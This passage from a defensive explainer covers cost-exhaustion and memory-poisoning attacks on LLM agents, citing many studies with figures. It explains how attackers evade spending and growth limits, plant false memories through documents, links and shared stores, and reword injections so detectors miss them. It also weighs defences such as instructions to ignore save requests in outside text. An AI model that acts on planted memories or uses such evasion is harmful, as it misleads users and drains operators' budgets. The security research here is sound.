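Sivaroopan and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can also target the checking model. They recommend running it separately from the main model with its own tight token limit, which is practical because it only has to return a verdict. If a prompt makes the checker reach that limit, the system can treat the prompt as suspicious and keep it for review. *From Shield to Target*, a 2026 study cited by Zhang and colleagues, examines attacks that use documents, tool results and shared memory to raise the cost and delay of such checking models.

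Software can measure how fast an agent's context grows without judging what the text means. At the middle setting used by Zhang and colleagues, the software stops an agent if its context grows by more than 10,000 tokens between two calls, or by a smaller amount that is large compared with the first prompt. This rule stopped 2 of 1,050 normal runs. The researchers also replayed records of 41 attacks, and a combination of limits on context size, growth, tool calls and spending stopped all of them. Without the growth rule, the combination stopped most types of attack two to four calls later.

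An attacker who knows the growth rule can stay below its threshold. In the purchasing example, a page with 20,000 unnecessary tokens would trigger the rule, but a series of pages with 8,000 each would not. Zhang and colleagues used their knowledge of the thresholds to construct seven sequences, most of them designed to evade the growth rule. The other limits stopped these, and the highest cost was $0.105 against a cap of $0.10. They calculated the sequences offline, so the result supports using several limits together but does not show how well the limits would work against a live attacker.

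### One budget per subtask and one pool for recovery

Bounded Autonomy combines spending limits with an outside check on progress. Before the agent starts, the software divides the task into a fixed set of subtasks. For the purchasing assistant, these might be choosing a supplier, placing the order and recording it in the accounts. The agent can plan freely within a subtask but can't add subtasks.

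The software gives each subtask a budget only once, when the subtasks before it are complete. It checks completion against trusted records, such as the company's order database, and ignores claims of success from the agent or a tool. After each subtask, it uses fixed rules to replace the conversation so far with a short summary, so a bloated supplier page isn't carried into the next subtask. It also freezes a subtask if the agent keeps making identical calls, repeatedly meets the same error or makes no progress.

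If a subtask freezes or runs out of money, the software can try to recover it with money from a separate pool that holds 10% of the total cap. All subtasks share the pool, nothing refills it, and the whole run gets at most three recovery attempts. Before each attempt, the software checks what has already happened, because a call that appeared to time out may have gone through, and repeating it could buy eighty chairs instead of forty. The software then gives the agent a fresh context built from verified records, without the suspicious material.

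Chen and colleagues tested the system on 127 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents use tools to help simulated customers. They compared it with an agent that had the same subtasks and tools but none of the new controls. Without an attack, both agents completed 76% of tasks with the model Qwen3.8-Flash and used about 180,000 tokens per task.

The table gives the results under attack with the same model. The token figures are for each attack's highest intensity, and the success rates are averages over all intensities.

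| Attack | Tokens, undefended | Tokens, defended | Reduction | Success with recovery | Success without recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversized tool outputs | 912,800 | About 211,000 | 76.9% | 64% | 23% |
| Persistent context | 274,700 | 212,800 | 22.5% | 58% | 21% |
| Error loops | 218,300 | 207,200 | 5.1% | 55% | 31% |

The reductions differ so much largely because some attacks raised use far more than others. Oversized outputs raised the undefended agent's use to five times its normal level, while fake errors raised it by only 22%, which left little to reduce. It is also unclear how much of the reduction came from the budgets. The summaries between subtasks would reduce rereading even without a cap, and Chen and colleagues tested only the recovery part of the system separately.

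The recovery results matter more to an operator choosing what to do at the cap. Under the persistent-context attack, the system with budgets but no recovery completed only 21% of tasks on average, while the undefended agent completed 57% at the highest intensity. The budgets alone therefore reduced task completion more than the attack did. Recovery restored most of the lost work and used less than 40% of the pool in each of the three attacks.

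Even with recovery, the defended agent sometimes completed fewer tasks than the undefended one. Under the strongest persistent-context attack, it completed 43% of tasks, against 57% for the undefended agent. Under the strongest error attack, it did slightly better, with 48% against 43%. With a second model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the defence cut token use by about 74% for the largest tool outputs, but the defended agent completed fewer tasks under the strongest persistent-context and error attacks.

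Chen and colleagues fixed the attack intensities in advance. Each task received one to four injected texts of the same size, a single padded result, or one to four fake timeouts, whatever the defence did. An adaptive adversary could use up a subtask's budget and then attack each recovery attempt the same way. The token limit should still hold, because it follows from the accounting, but task success rates could be much lower.

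The design also requires tasks that software can divide in advance and check against trusted records, such as placing an order. It doesn't suit open-ended research, because no database can confirm that the agent has found enough.

### How an attacker can use the cap

Once a cap exists, an attacker can make a task fail by using up the victim's budget, and a lower cap makes this easier. A competitor might prefer a failed task to a larger bill. For example, its page could use up the purchasing assistant's budget, so that the assistant abandons the order whenever it reads that page before a rival's.

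The table shows the effect for the purchasing assistant if the software reserves money before each call, as described above. The bill is based on an attack on a tenth of orders. The last column shows how much padding in the first tool result would stop a normal six-step order before its last step.

| Cap per session | Normal-sized steps allowed | Highest total bill | Padding that makes an order fail |
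|---|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | 5.9 times normal, in the sixty-step attack | None |
| 10 times normal cost | 24 | 1.9 times normal | About 109,000 tokens |
| 5 times | 16 | 1.4 times normal | About 48,000 tokens |
| 2 times | 9 | 1.1 times normal | About 11,000 tokens |

Reducing the cap from 5 times to 2 times the normal cost saves little money and makes the orders much easier to disrupt. Limiting the size of tool results helps more. If the software cuts every result to 3,000 tokens, three times the usual size, an attacker who fills every result adds at most 30,000 input tokens over six steps. This costs $0.06, so the order can finish even under the lowest cap in the table. To reach the cap, the attacker would have to add steps, which gives the software more chances to detect that the task is not progressing.

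Shared caps are riskier because one attacker can stop everyone's work. Suppose the company also sets a daily cap of $246, twice its normal spending. Without a limit on each session, 21 hostile sessions of sixty steps would use up the spare money, and the assistant would stop before it had handled all the day's orders. With a session cap of 5 times the normal cost, the attacker would need about 250 sessions. Operators can reduce the risk further by giving each department its own share of the daily budget, or by having the system alert a person before the daily cap stops the service.

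### How high to set the cap

A cap can reasonably start from the cost of normal sessions, measured separately for each kind of task. A cap set at the average would stop many legitimate long tasks. Chen and colleagues take the cost of the most expensive subtask in each normal training task and find the level that covers 95% of these tasks. They then raise that level according to how far similar estimates fell short on tasks left out of the calculation, and add a margin of 2%. At these settings, the correction needs at least nineteen training tasks. The researchers warn that it does not guarantee that 95% of future tasks will fit within the cap.

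The method gives every subtask in a domain the same budget, unless a subtask's first call needs more. This is simple, but if a subtask normally uses little of its budget, an attacker can greatly increase its spending without reaching the cap. An operator with enough records could set a separate budget for each kind of subtask.

Testing the cap on long but legitimate tasks can reveal expensive mistakes. Zhang and colleagues gave an agent 24 workflows with ten checkpoints each and a fixed cap of $0.10. The cap stopped nine workflows, each after it had passed nine checkpoints. The operator would have paid for almost all of the work and received no result. In another test, a limit of five consecutive tool calls interrupted all 60 workflows of eight to twelve steps. The interruptions stopped when the researchers applied that limit only to sessions whose context was growing abnormally.

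The same researchers also tried releasing money in stages. The agent began with $0.10, and the software raised the limit to $0.13 and then $0.16 as it confirmed that the agent had passed more checkpoints. No workflow ran out of money before finishing, and the agent completed 22 of 24, compared with 13 under the fixed cap. The average cost per session rose from about $0.10 to $0.11. The comparison can't show how much the checkpoints helped, because a fixed cap of $0.16 might have done as well for honest tasks. Staged release should have an advantage under attack, because a session that makes no progress would stop at $0.10, but this experiment included no attacks.

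For tasks that software can't check, the operator can pause the session at the cap and ask a person whether to continue. That person should see what the agent has finished, what it has spent and which text came just before the extra steps. If they approved more money based on the agent's account of its progress, the attacker would get another chance, since the agent may sincerely report that the planted work is necessary.

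Operators should set the cap using sessions they have reviewed and keep it fixed until the next review. If the software recalculated the cap automatically from recent spending, an attacker could raise it by gradually increasing spending per session. Operators should also take new measurements when they change models, because token use can differ between them. In Chen and colleagues' tests without an attack, the undefended agent used 277,000 tokens per telecom task with Qwen and 177,000 with DeepSeek.

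## Trace how outside content becomes stored state

A poisoned memory does harm only if the system stores the attacker's content, a later session retrieves it, and the agent acts on it. The attacker has the most influence over storage, by supplying a page, file or message that the agent processes. Retrieval and action happen in later sessions, which the attacker usually can't see.

Defenders can break this chain at any point, but they first need to know every route by which outside text can reach a store. The most obvious route is a tool for saving memories. Other processes save text in the background, and the user and the agent's owner may not notice.

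### The routes into memory

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four write channels, which differ in what starts the write and what determines the entry's content. The last column applies each channel to the purchasing assistant.

| Write channel | What starts the write | What decides the content | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | Text that tells the agent to save something | The instruction itself | A supplier's page asks the agent to record the supplier as preferred |
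| Standing policy | Content that seems to fit a general rule, such as saving relevant information | The model's judgement | A price list states as plain fact that the company buys all its furniture there |
| Compaction | The context reaches a size limit, or the session ends | The model's summary | The page repeats the claim in several places, so the summary keeps it |
| Experience turned into procedure | The agent completes a new kind of task or recovers from an error | The model's judgement that the steps are worth reusing | The agent follows a step from the page, and its saved routine repeats that step on later orders |

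Compaction summarises an agent's long history, and some agents then keep the summary in persistent memory. An outsider can influence when this happens, because a long web page or tool result uses up context. Padding that raises the operator's bill can therefore also make the agent summarise while a false claim is still in its context. An operator who introduces summaries to save tokens should check whether the agent keeps them after the session, because each summary it keeps is a write to memory.

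Dash and colleagues trace the four channels to nine weaknesses. Two are in the model, which can't reliably separate instructions from data or keep track of which source a statement came from. Two more are in the prompts, which give vague rules on what to save and don't distinguish between sources in their instructions for compaction.

The other five are in the surrounding software. Once the agent decides to save an entry, nothing checks it before it is stored. User messages, web pages, tool results and old memories share one context. Outsiders can influence when compaction happens. Nothing inspects the skills that the agent creates. Some agents also revise their skills after each use and treat every error-free run as confirmation, so a harmful step becomes more firmly established each time it works. An operator or developer can address seven of the nine without waiting for a better model.

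A defender can make an inventory by starting from the stores and working backwards. The stores may include notes about users, session summaries, searchable document collections, records of past tasks that the agent reuses as examples, skills, and settings files that the agent reads at start-up. For each store, the defender should note what can trigger a write, which text the writing component reads, whether anything checks the entry, and whose sessions will read it later.

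Documentation may omit some routes, so the list is worth testing. The defender can put a harmless invented fact in a web page, have the agent process the page, and search every store for that fact after the session ends and again after compaction. Asking a related question in a new session then shows whether the agent retrieves and uses the fact.

### How often six kinds of attack succeeded

Dash and colleagues used much the same procedure with hostile content. Their benchmark has 3,240 test cases in six classes of attack. They ran it on OpenClaw and on Hermes, an agent from Nous Research that can write its own skills. Both agents used the language model GPT-OSS-120B and their default memory settings. After each task, another language model judged whether the store contained the planted instruction. If it did, the researchers opened a new session, asked a related question and checked whether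 the response reflected the instruction.

The columns headed "both" multiply the two measured rates. They give the share of all attempts that changed the agent's later behaviour.

| Attack | OpenClaw: written | Acted on, if written | Both | Hermes: written | Acted on, if written | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request to save something | 18% | 44% | 8% | 43% | 86% | 37% |
| Request that takes effect when the user gives an ordinary reply, such as "yes" | 68% | 14% | 9% | 76% | 93% | 70% |
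| Repeated claim that a summary keeps | 45% | 11% | 5% | 85% | 70% | 59% |
| False statement presented as ordinary fact | 8% | 6% | 0.5% | 65% | 42% | 27% |
| False record of a past success | 32% | 12% | 4% | 73% | 35% | 26% |
| Harmful step absorbed into a skill | Not applicable | | | 58% | 62% | 36% |

How often an attack is written to memory can be a poor guide to how often it changes later behaviour. The request that waits for a "yes" entered OpenClaw's memory in 68% of attempts but changed its later behaviour in only 9%. Hermes stored the same attack slightly more often and acted on it almost every time.

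Dash and colleagues attribute the difference to memory design. Hermes has a more permissive rule for saving, and it compacts its memory at only 2,200 characters. It also loads stored entries into its prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw reads its memory only when the agent calls a search tool. Because the two agents differ in all these ways, the experiment can't show how much each difference contributes.

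Existing injection filters caught false statements presented as fact much less often than explicit commands. This kind of attack changed Hermes's behaviour in more than one attempt in four, but OpenClaw's in only about one in 200. The rules for saving and loading memories may protect an operator against it better than scanning the incoming text.

These rates are approximate. For email, Slack and web pages, the researchers supplied the hostile content beside the user's request and labelled it as untrusted, instead of letting the agent fetch it. A deployed agent may see no such label. They also tested only one model and no stores shared by several users.

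### What gets written

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured all three stages on six models. Their attacker controls one document and knows nothing about the user's stored memories or future conversations. When the user asks an assistant about the document, hidden text in it leads the assistant to store a false memory about the user, such as that they prefer a certain brand or always want exported files sent to a certain address.

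The researchers made 700 pairs, each combining a document with a false memory. The documents came from fifteen sources, including news articles, court filings and code. In 500 pairs the false memory was meant to change the assistant's answers, and in the other 200 to change how an agent uses its tools. An automated search produced a single reusable text pattern, so the attacker did not need to tailor the attack to each document.

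When the model controlled its own memory, write rates ranged from 6.5% (Claude Sonnet 4.6, with memories meant to change actions) to 99.8% (GPT-5.5, with memories meant to change answers). The English attack text worked about as well inside documents in twenty other languages.

Some systems use a separate model, the memory manager, to save memories. In this experiment the manager read only the user's question and the assistant's reply, so the false memory had to appear in the reply before the manager could save it. This lowered most write rates, to between 5.5% and 86.4%. Write rates also depended on which model was the manager. In a smaller test with five managers, the average was 24% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 64% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

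The software around the model can matter even more. Pulipaka and colleagues reconstructed the setups of three providers, partly from publicly circulated copies of their prompts, and ran each provider's model in the other two setups. GPT-5.5 stored the false memory in 97% of cases in the GPT-style setup, 3% in the Claude-style setup and 1% in the Gemini-style setup. The researchers swapped the prompts, the memory tools and the way documents are presented all at once, so the cause of the drop is uncertain. Still, a model's published write rate is a poor guide to its rate in someone else's product.

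Failed attempts usually left no warning. When an attempt to change answers failed because the model stored nothing, Claude openly rejected the planted request in 42% of cases. The other five models did so in at most about 4% of cases, and usually answered the user's question without mentioning the request. An operator who relies on users to report suspicious documents will therefore miss most failed attacks, which could have given early warning of a successful one.

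### What gets retrieved

Once a false memory is stored, its effect depends largely on what the user asks next. When a separate model chose which memories were relevant, it retrieved the false one for 90% to 98% of related questions. For unrelated questions, it retrieved false memories about preferences and beliefs 3% to 8% of the time, and those aimed at actions 13% to 18% of the time.

Other retrieval methods offer less protection. Many systems use embedding search, which represents each text as a list of numbers and returns the stored entries closest to the question. Pulipaka and colleagues tested embedding search on stores of 40 to 60 memories. For unrelated questions, it returned false preferences and beliefs in 34% to 44% of cases when it fetched fifteen entries, but in 3% to 6% when it fetched five.

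Fetching fewer entries did not help against false memories aimed at an agent's actions. The search returned them for 98% or 99% of unrelated requests, whether it fetched five entries or fifteen. The researchers say this is because a false rule about handling files or running commands resembles most requests people make to an agent. Some assistants, including ChatGPT, put every stored memory in the context, so a false one always reaches the model.

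### What the agent acts on

When the assistant answered a related question with the false memory in its context, the memory influenced its answer in 42% of cases with GPT-5.4 and 85% with DeepSeek V4 Pro. In a simulated agent environment, the agent carried out or attempted the planted action in between 60% (Claude) and 89% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of related tasks, and in 6% to 17% of unrelated tasks.

Pulipaka and colleagues conclude that models mistake the false memory for useful background. If an assistant's memory falsely records that a user has a health condition, the assistant will adapt its advice, and the answer will look considerate. The type of work also made a large difference. Agents took up the planted action in 27 of 30 server-administration tasks but only 5 of 54 social-media tasks.

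Memories meant to leak private data were among the hardest to get a model to save. Once stored, however, they succeeded more often than any other kind of planted memory, with every model. A model's refusal to save such a memory therefore offers little protection if it could reach the store by another route, such as a shared folder or a compromised database.

### Multiply the three stages

The chance that an attack works from start to finish is the product of three rates:

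written × retrieved if written × acted on if retrieved

Each stage's rate must come from cases that passed the stage before. For Kimi K2.6, when false memories were meant to change answers and a related question came later, the product of the separately measured rates is 0.95 × 0.91 × 0.78 ≈ 0.67. When Pulipaka and colleagues followed the same cases through all three stages, the attack succeeded in 69.0%. A small difference is expected because the first rate covers all 500 documents, while the 69.0% figure covers the 100 that had a related question.

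The table shows complete chains for the five models that have this measurement. The tests used related questions and a separate model for retrieval. The first four columns of figures cover memories meant to change answers.

| Model | Written | Retrieved, if written | Acted on, if retrieved | Complete chain | Complete chain for planted actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94% | 96% | 46% | 41% | 63% |
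| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 95% | 61% | 58% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 88% | 83% | 52% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 97% | 83% | 74% | 60% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 99% | 95% | 73% | 69% | 66% |

The stage that stops the attack varies by model. GPT-5.4 stored nearly every false preference but often disregarded it later. Claude resisted planted actions entirely by refusing to save them. It stored three of 100 such memories, and later retrieved and acted on all three.

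For unrelated questions, the complete chain succeeded in at most 1% of cases for answers and at most 5% for actions. These rates are for a single later session, but a stored entry can affect many sessions. Of the 100 planted actions tested with unrelated tasks, Gemini stored 66 and acted on 5 of those 66, or 7.6%. If each later session carried that risk independently, the chance of at least one harmful action in twenty sessions would be 1 − 0.924²⁰, or about 79%. The true figure is probably lower because some entries will come up repeatedly and others never, but a low rate per session can still add up to a serious risk for people who use the assistant every day.

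The researchers also tried 25 attacks on each of four live products. ChatGPT and Claude stored the false memory in 24 cases each, Kimi in 22 and Gemini in 16. These numbers are not general success rates, because the researchers chose only attacks that had already worked on the same model in the laboratory, but they are evidence that the laboratory setups resembled the products. The live tests covered only the storing of the memory. Some of the failures on Gemini were ambiguous because it sometimes reported saving a memory when none was visible.

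### Stores that several users share

According to *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), *AgentPoison* (2024) assumes that the attacker has direct access to the memory or document store. MINJA (2025) drops that assumption, and its attacker is an ordinary user of an agent that keeps one memory for all its users, such as a hospital assistant that reuses past questions and answers as examples.

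In a MINJA attack, the attacker asks normal-looking questions that contain a false link, such as a claim that one patient's records are now under another patient's number. The agent stores its own reasoning about the question, including the false link. The attacker then repeats the question with less and less of the explanation, so that the final entry looks like routine work. When a doctor later asks about the first patient, the agent may retrieve that entry and return the second patient's data. MINJA reports that the malicious records entered memory in over 95% of attempts and produced the wrong result in over 70% on most datasets.

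For the purchasing assistant, the equivalent attacker would be an employee, a contractor or anyone with a stolen account. The inventory should therefore record who can write to a store as well as who reads it. An entry in a shared store can affect everyone who asks a similar question, while one in a user's private memory affects only that user.

*MemMorph* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses poisoned memory to change which tool an agent chooses. In its scenarios, the agent can legitimately use either a careful tool or a risky one. For example, it could diagnose a faulty server or shut it down. The attacker plants three records in a store of 300. One looks like a technical fact, one like a report of a past incident and one like a company policy. All three favour the risky tool, but none contains an instruction to use it.

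Across ten models and three benchmarks, the agent chose the risky tool in 50.5% to 85.9% of tasks. These results assume that the attacker can write to the store directly. Planting the records through conversation instead lowered success by 9.9% on average. Three records of different types worked better than three of the same type, which suggests that the agent treated their agreement as corroboration, even though one person may have written them all.

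Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker can run a copy of the software that rewrites entries before storage, which is realistic for open-source agents but less so for closed products. They tested single tool choices, not long tasks in which a person might notice the mistake.

*Zombie Agents* (2026) describes self-reinforcing injections against agents that keep revising what they have learned. Dash and colleagues identify the same danger in skills that an agent refines after each use.

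### When true records compete with false ones

Many of these experiments use small or nearly empty stores, which may exaggerate the danger. Sunil and colleagues retested MINJA on a health records agent. They planted 50 versions of the false link, all about the same two patients. With an empty memory, the attack succeeded in 62% of attempts with GPT-4o-mini and 53% with Llama 3.1 8B. With six genuine records already in the store, two of them about the targeted patient, those rates fell to about 7% and zero, respectively.

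Genuine records displaced the false ones in the agent's retrieval results. The agent retrieved the three stored questions that needed the fewest single-character changes to match the new question. The attacker's entries contained a second patient's number, so they matched less closely than ordinary questions about the first patient.

This protection weakened when the agent retrieved more records. When it retrieved ten, the attack succeeded in 38% of attempts with GPT-4o-mini and 27% with Llama. By then the store held six genuine records and four planted by the attacker, so the agent was reading all of them.

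Sunil and colleagues argue that poisoning would be much harder in a hospital with millions of records. This is plausible for a patient with a long history, but their explanation suggests that only records on the same subject compete with the false one. A new patient may have no such records, and the purchasing assistant's memory may have none for a new supplier.

*MemMorph* gives another reason not to rely on a large store for protection. Its attack still succeeded in 43.1% of tasks after the store had grown from 300 ordinary records to 2,000. The planted records closely match the questions users are likely to ask, so adding ordinary records pushes them out of the results more slowly.

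Trusted records outside the memory can also help counter a false entry. If the purchasing assistant looks up delivery dates in the order database before choosing a supplier, it sees the real dates as well as any planted note about punctual deliveries. This helps only with facts that a database holds. No official record contradicts a false note that an employee prefers a certain brand, and Pulipaka and colleagues found commercial claims of this kind among the easiest to get written into memory.

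### Attempts outside the laboratory

Dash and colleagues list Google's Gemini and Amazon Bedrock, a service for building AI applications, among the real-world cases. They cite reports from a security blog (February 2025) and from Unit 42, the threat-research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks (October 2025). Security researchers publish their own demonstrations as well as attacks they find in use, so these cases are better evidence that the products were vulnerable than that anyone exploited them for gain.

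In February, security researchers at Microsoft (2026) reported that companies were hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons. When a user clicks one, the link sends their AI assistant a prompt that asks for a summary and also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source, or to recommend it first. Microsoft found more than 50 different such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, and noted that free tools for making them were available. The count covers attempts, so it doesn't show how often they worked.

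These buttons use a route that the main experiments leave out. Dash and colleagues assume that an attacker cannot send messages as the user, and Pulipaka and colleagues put the attack in a document. But a prompt carried by a link can reach the assistant as if the user had typed it. A rule that allows memory writes only at the user's request would let such a prompt through, unless the software also records that the text came from a link. Defenders should therefore list every feature that can fill in a message for the user, such as links, buttons and browser extensions, as a route into memory.

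## Control what is written to memory and what is read back

Software can defend against harmful memories from outside text at several stages. It can scan a document before the agent reads it, restrict what the agent saves, screen what the agent retrieves, or block actions based on untrusted memories. Defences at the earlier stages mostly try to recognise hostile text, which attackers can reword. Those at the later stages depend more on where the text came from, which is harder to fake, but they also block some legitimate work.

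### Scan documents before the agent reads them

A scanner flags or removes text that looks like an attack, which works only if hostile text looks different from ordinary text. Dash and colleagues tested four prompt-injection detectors against their memory-poisoning attacks, then adapted three of the detectors to memory poisoning.

| Detector | Attacks caught | False alarms | Caught after adaptation | False alarms after adaptation |
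|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38% | 0.3% | 48% | 5.3% |
| DataFilter | 23% | 53% | Not adapted | Not adapted |
| CommandSans | 52% | 45% | 61% | 8.7% |
| PromptArmor | 68% | 1.0% | 61.6% | 2.67% |

PromptArmor, which uses a large language model to look for injected text, had the best balance, and adapting it made it slightly worse. The original version caught 84% of attacks that used commands, conditional requests or repetition, but only 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary facts, records of past work or useful procedures.

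Even a low rate of false alarms matters when hostile documents are rare. Suppose a company's agents read 10,000 documents a day and ten of them are hostile. The adapted PromptArmor would catch about six and also flag about 267 harmless documents, so only one flag in 44 would be correct. If the software deleted all flagged text, the agents would lose any useful facts in that text.

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, found that changing an attack's tone could get it past a detector. They planted false memories through emails and calendar invitations. PromptArmor, running on GPT-5.4-mini, detected 85% of the messages that gave direct orders but only 6% of those that made polite requests or stated false facts. DataFilter detected neither kind.

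Pulipaka and colleagues had better results against their own attack. Their best scanner, which used the model Gemma-4-26B, scored above 0.96 for locating the planted text. They also trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of the document. With as few as 125 training documents, a probe ranked a hostile document above a clean one more than 95% of the time. The probes need access to the model's internals, which customers of closed models don't have. The probes also seem to detect the planted request to save something, so they may be less useful against a false fact planted without one.

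### Tell the model to distrust outside text, and mark that text

An operator can instruct the agent to ignore requests in documents to save a memory. The software can also put markers around outside text and remind the model not to form memories from that text. Both methods depend on the model following the operator's instruction when the attacker's text contradicts it.

Pulipaka and colleagues tested four defences: a simple instruction, an instruction refined by automated search against evasive attacks, marking, and the simple instruction combined with marking. They ran their original attack and an adapted version, made by repeating the attack search with access to the defended prompt.

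The optimised instructions cut Kimi K2.6's write rate from 95.0% to 6.2%, but the adapted attack raised it to 64.6%. It also raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate from 0.4% to 25.2% and GPT-5.5's from 1.2% to 15.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stored nothing under either attack. The table covers memories meant to change the assistant's answers and shows the higher of the two attacks' write rates.

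| Model | No defence | Simple instruction | Optimised instructions | Marking | Simple instruction and marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 96.8% | 2.6% | 84.0% | 26.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 94.6% | 15.2% | 4.8% | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 21.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 98.8% | 64.6% | 4.8% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 96.6% | 25.2% | 78.8% | 68.2% |

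The best choice depends on the model. Marking worked well for Kimi and badly for DeepSeek, while GPT-5.4 needed the optimised instructions. An operator therefore has to test the exact prompt with the exact model, and retest after changing either.

These rates may also be too low. The adapted attack did worse than the original against marking on DeepSeek (67.4% versus 78.8%), so the search evidently did not always find the strongest attack.

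With the instructions in place, all the models still saved memories reliably when the user asked them to. That test doesn't cover facts that a user would want the agent to pick up from a document, such as a supplier's new delivery times. A model that obeys a strict rule against saving outside text will lose those facts.

### Why a low write rate is weak protection

With the optimised instructions, GPT-5.4 stored the false memory in only 2.6% of cases under the adapted attack. But an attacker can try many times, and a stored memory remains after the failed attempts are over. If each hostile document succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n documents succeeds is:

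1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At a write rate of 2.6% per document, the chance that at least one of 100 hostile documents causes a write to memory is 1 − 0.974¹⁰⁰, or about 93%. The chance passes 50% after 27 documents. To keep it below 5% over 100 documents, the write rate would have to be about 0.05%, or one in 2,000.

Tests of ordinary size can't confirm a rate that low. If a model stores nothing in 500 attempts, its true rate could still be as high as 0.6% (at 95% confidence), which would give the attacker a 45% chance of succeeding at least once over 100 documents.

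Real attempts are not fully independent. An attacker who sends the same text 100 times may fail every time for the same reason, although varying the text would make the attempts more independent. A stored entry also does harm only if it reaches a later session and influences the agent. Even so, an agent that reads email from strangers every day needs protection that does not depend on the model refusing every time.

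### Restrict what the agent may save

Software can enforce simple rules about saving to memory without judging whether a text is hostile. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) tested three such rules on an email assistant. In the attack, a single email from the attacker plants a memory that does nothing until the user mentions a sensitive subject, such as tax or health. The memory then makes the assistant email the user's message to the attacker.

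The researchers used an automated search to redesign the attack email for each subject, type of memory and defence. They then ran 100 ordinary sessions before the user raised the sensitive subject. Without a defence, the attack succeeded in up to 100% of tests with Gemini 3.1 Pro and up to 85% with GPT-5-mini. The table gives results for Gemini with a searchable store of past conversations.

| Rule | Attack success | Average success on ordinary tasks | Main loss |
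|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 85% | 99% | None |
| Save only the user's own words | 5% | 89% | The assistant forgets its own earlier suggestions |
| Save nothing more in a session after reading email | 5% | 71% | The assistant forgets what it learned in sessions that opened the inbox |
| Store text in pieces of at most 80 characters | 30% | 89% | Longer facts lose detail |

Each rate comes from twenty test cases, four for each of five subjects, so one success adds 5 percentage points and small differences between the rates mean little. The length limit was clearly the weakest rule. When the assistant kept its memories as an explicit list, Gemini's attack success rate stayed at 85% with the limit in place, because an attacker can write a shorter instruction.

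Performance on some tasks fell much more than the average. When the assistant saved only the user's words, its success at recalling its own suggestions fell from 95% to 25%, while its performance on most other tasks hardly changed. The purchasing assistant reads suppliers' pages in nearly every session, so a rule against saving anything after reading one would leave it with almost no memory. Saving only employees' words would keep their preferences but lose what the assistant had learned about suppliers.

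Saving only the user's words also assumes that the user is honest and wrote the message. This rule would not stop an employee who poisons a shared store, or a link that fills in a prompt for the user. The software must also do the saving itself, because Das and colleagues could not enforce the rule reliably when the model made its own calls to the memory tool, even with repeated instructions.

### Score each proposed memory

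Scoring is more flexible because it can admit useful outside facts and reject suspicious ones. Sunil and colleagues gave each memory proposed for a health records agent a trust score between 0 and 1. The score combined checks on the safety of the agent's code, the code's relevance to the question and the correctness of the answer with checks for known patterns of poisoning.

With GPT-4o-mini as both agent and guard, the system rejected all 23 proposed memories, whose scores averaged about 0.28. This kept out poisoned entries but left the memory empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the system accepted 82 of 151 proposed memories, and 54 of those 82 were poisoned. Every accepted memory had a perfect score of 1.0, so no threshold could have separated the poisoned ones from the rest. Sunil and colleagues conclude that the score filtered for the model's confidence, not for safety. They suggest checking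 claims against a trusted database, which would expose a false link between two patients' records.

Torres and colleagues built a scoring system called AM-Sentry, with three levels of strictness. The middle level shows how the choice of formula can let attacks through. A language model scores a proposed memory's usefulness for future tasks, its reliability, its origin and its type. The software then saves the memory only if it passes two tests:

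- 0.6 × usefulness + 0.4 × reliability is more than 0.4.
- type × (1 − origin) is less than 0.6.

Type is 1.0 for an instruction, 0.7 for a work procedure and 0.1 for contact details. Origin is 1.0 for the user and 0.2 for an untrusted email. An instruction from an untrusted email scores 1.0 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.8 on the second test, so the software rejects it. A procedure from the same email scores 0.56 and passes. A false change of address scores 0.08. If the judge considers it essential for future tasks, it also passes the first test, even with a reliability of zero.

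This may help explain why the middle level still admitted 70% to 84% of the attacks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and at least 71% with GPT-5.4-mini. Das and colleagues' rules would reject such an address because of its source, however useful it looked.

The strictest level uses a seven-item checklist and rejects any memory that could seriously change the agent's behaviour. A second model then looks for signs that the proposed memory manipulated the first judge. This level admitted an average of 15% of attacks with GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with about 98% with no defence. With the small model Llama 3.1 8B, it admitted 77%, so the method needs a capable judge.

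The defence lost little useful memory in a simulated working week. For the agent that Torres and colleagues analyse in most detail, the answers' similarity to the reference answers fell by at most a few hundredths on most models. However, the attackers in these tests did not know about the defence. The researchers also chose the weights by intuition, and an attacker could write messages that score well on the checklist.

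### Harm that no single entry contains

Checking each entry separately can miss an attack that depends on several of them, even if every check is correct. The purchasing assistant might save three notes on different days: that a supplier has a second ordering address, that orders sent there arrive sooner, and the address itself. Each note could be true of an honest supplier, but together they lead the assistant to send the company's orders to the attacker.

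*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of attack and two others. It ran a benchmark of 1,227 hand-checked cases on agents using ten models. Some cases use a single false record, some split the false claim across several records, and some plant a dormant record that matters only in a particular later situation, such as preparing a monthly report. The table shows how often the agent gave the attacker's intended response under six of the conditions tested, averaged over the models, and how often it answered correctly without an attack.

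| Defence | Single record | Split across records | Dormant record | Correct without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 52% | 77% | 94.4% |
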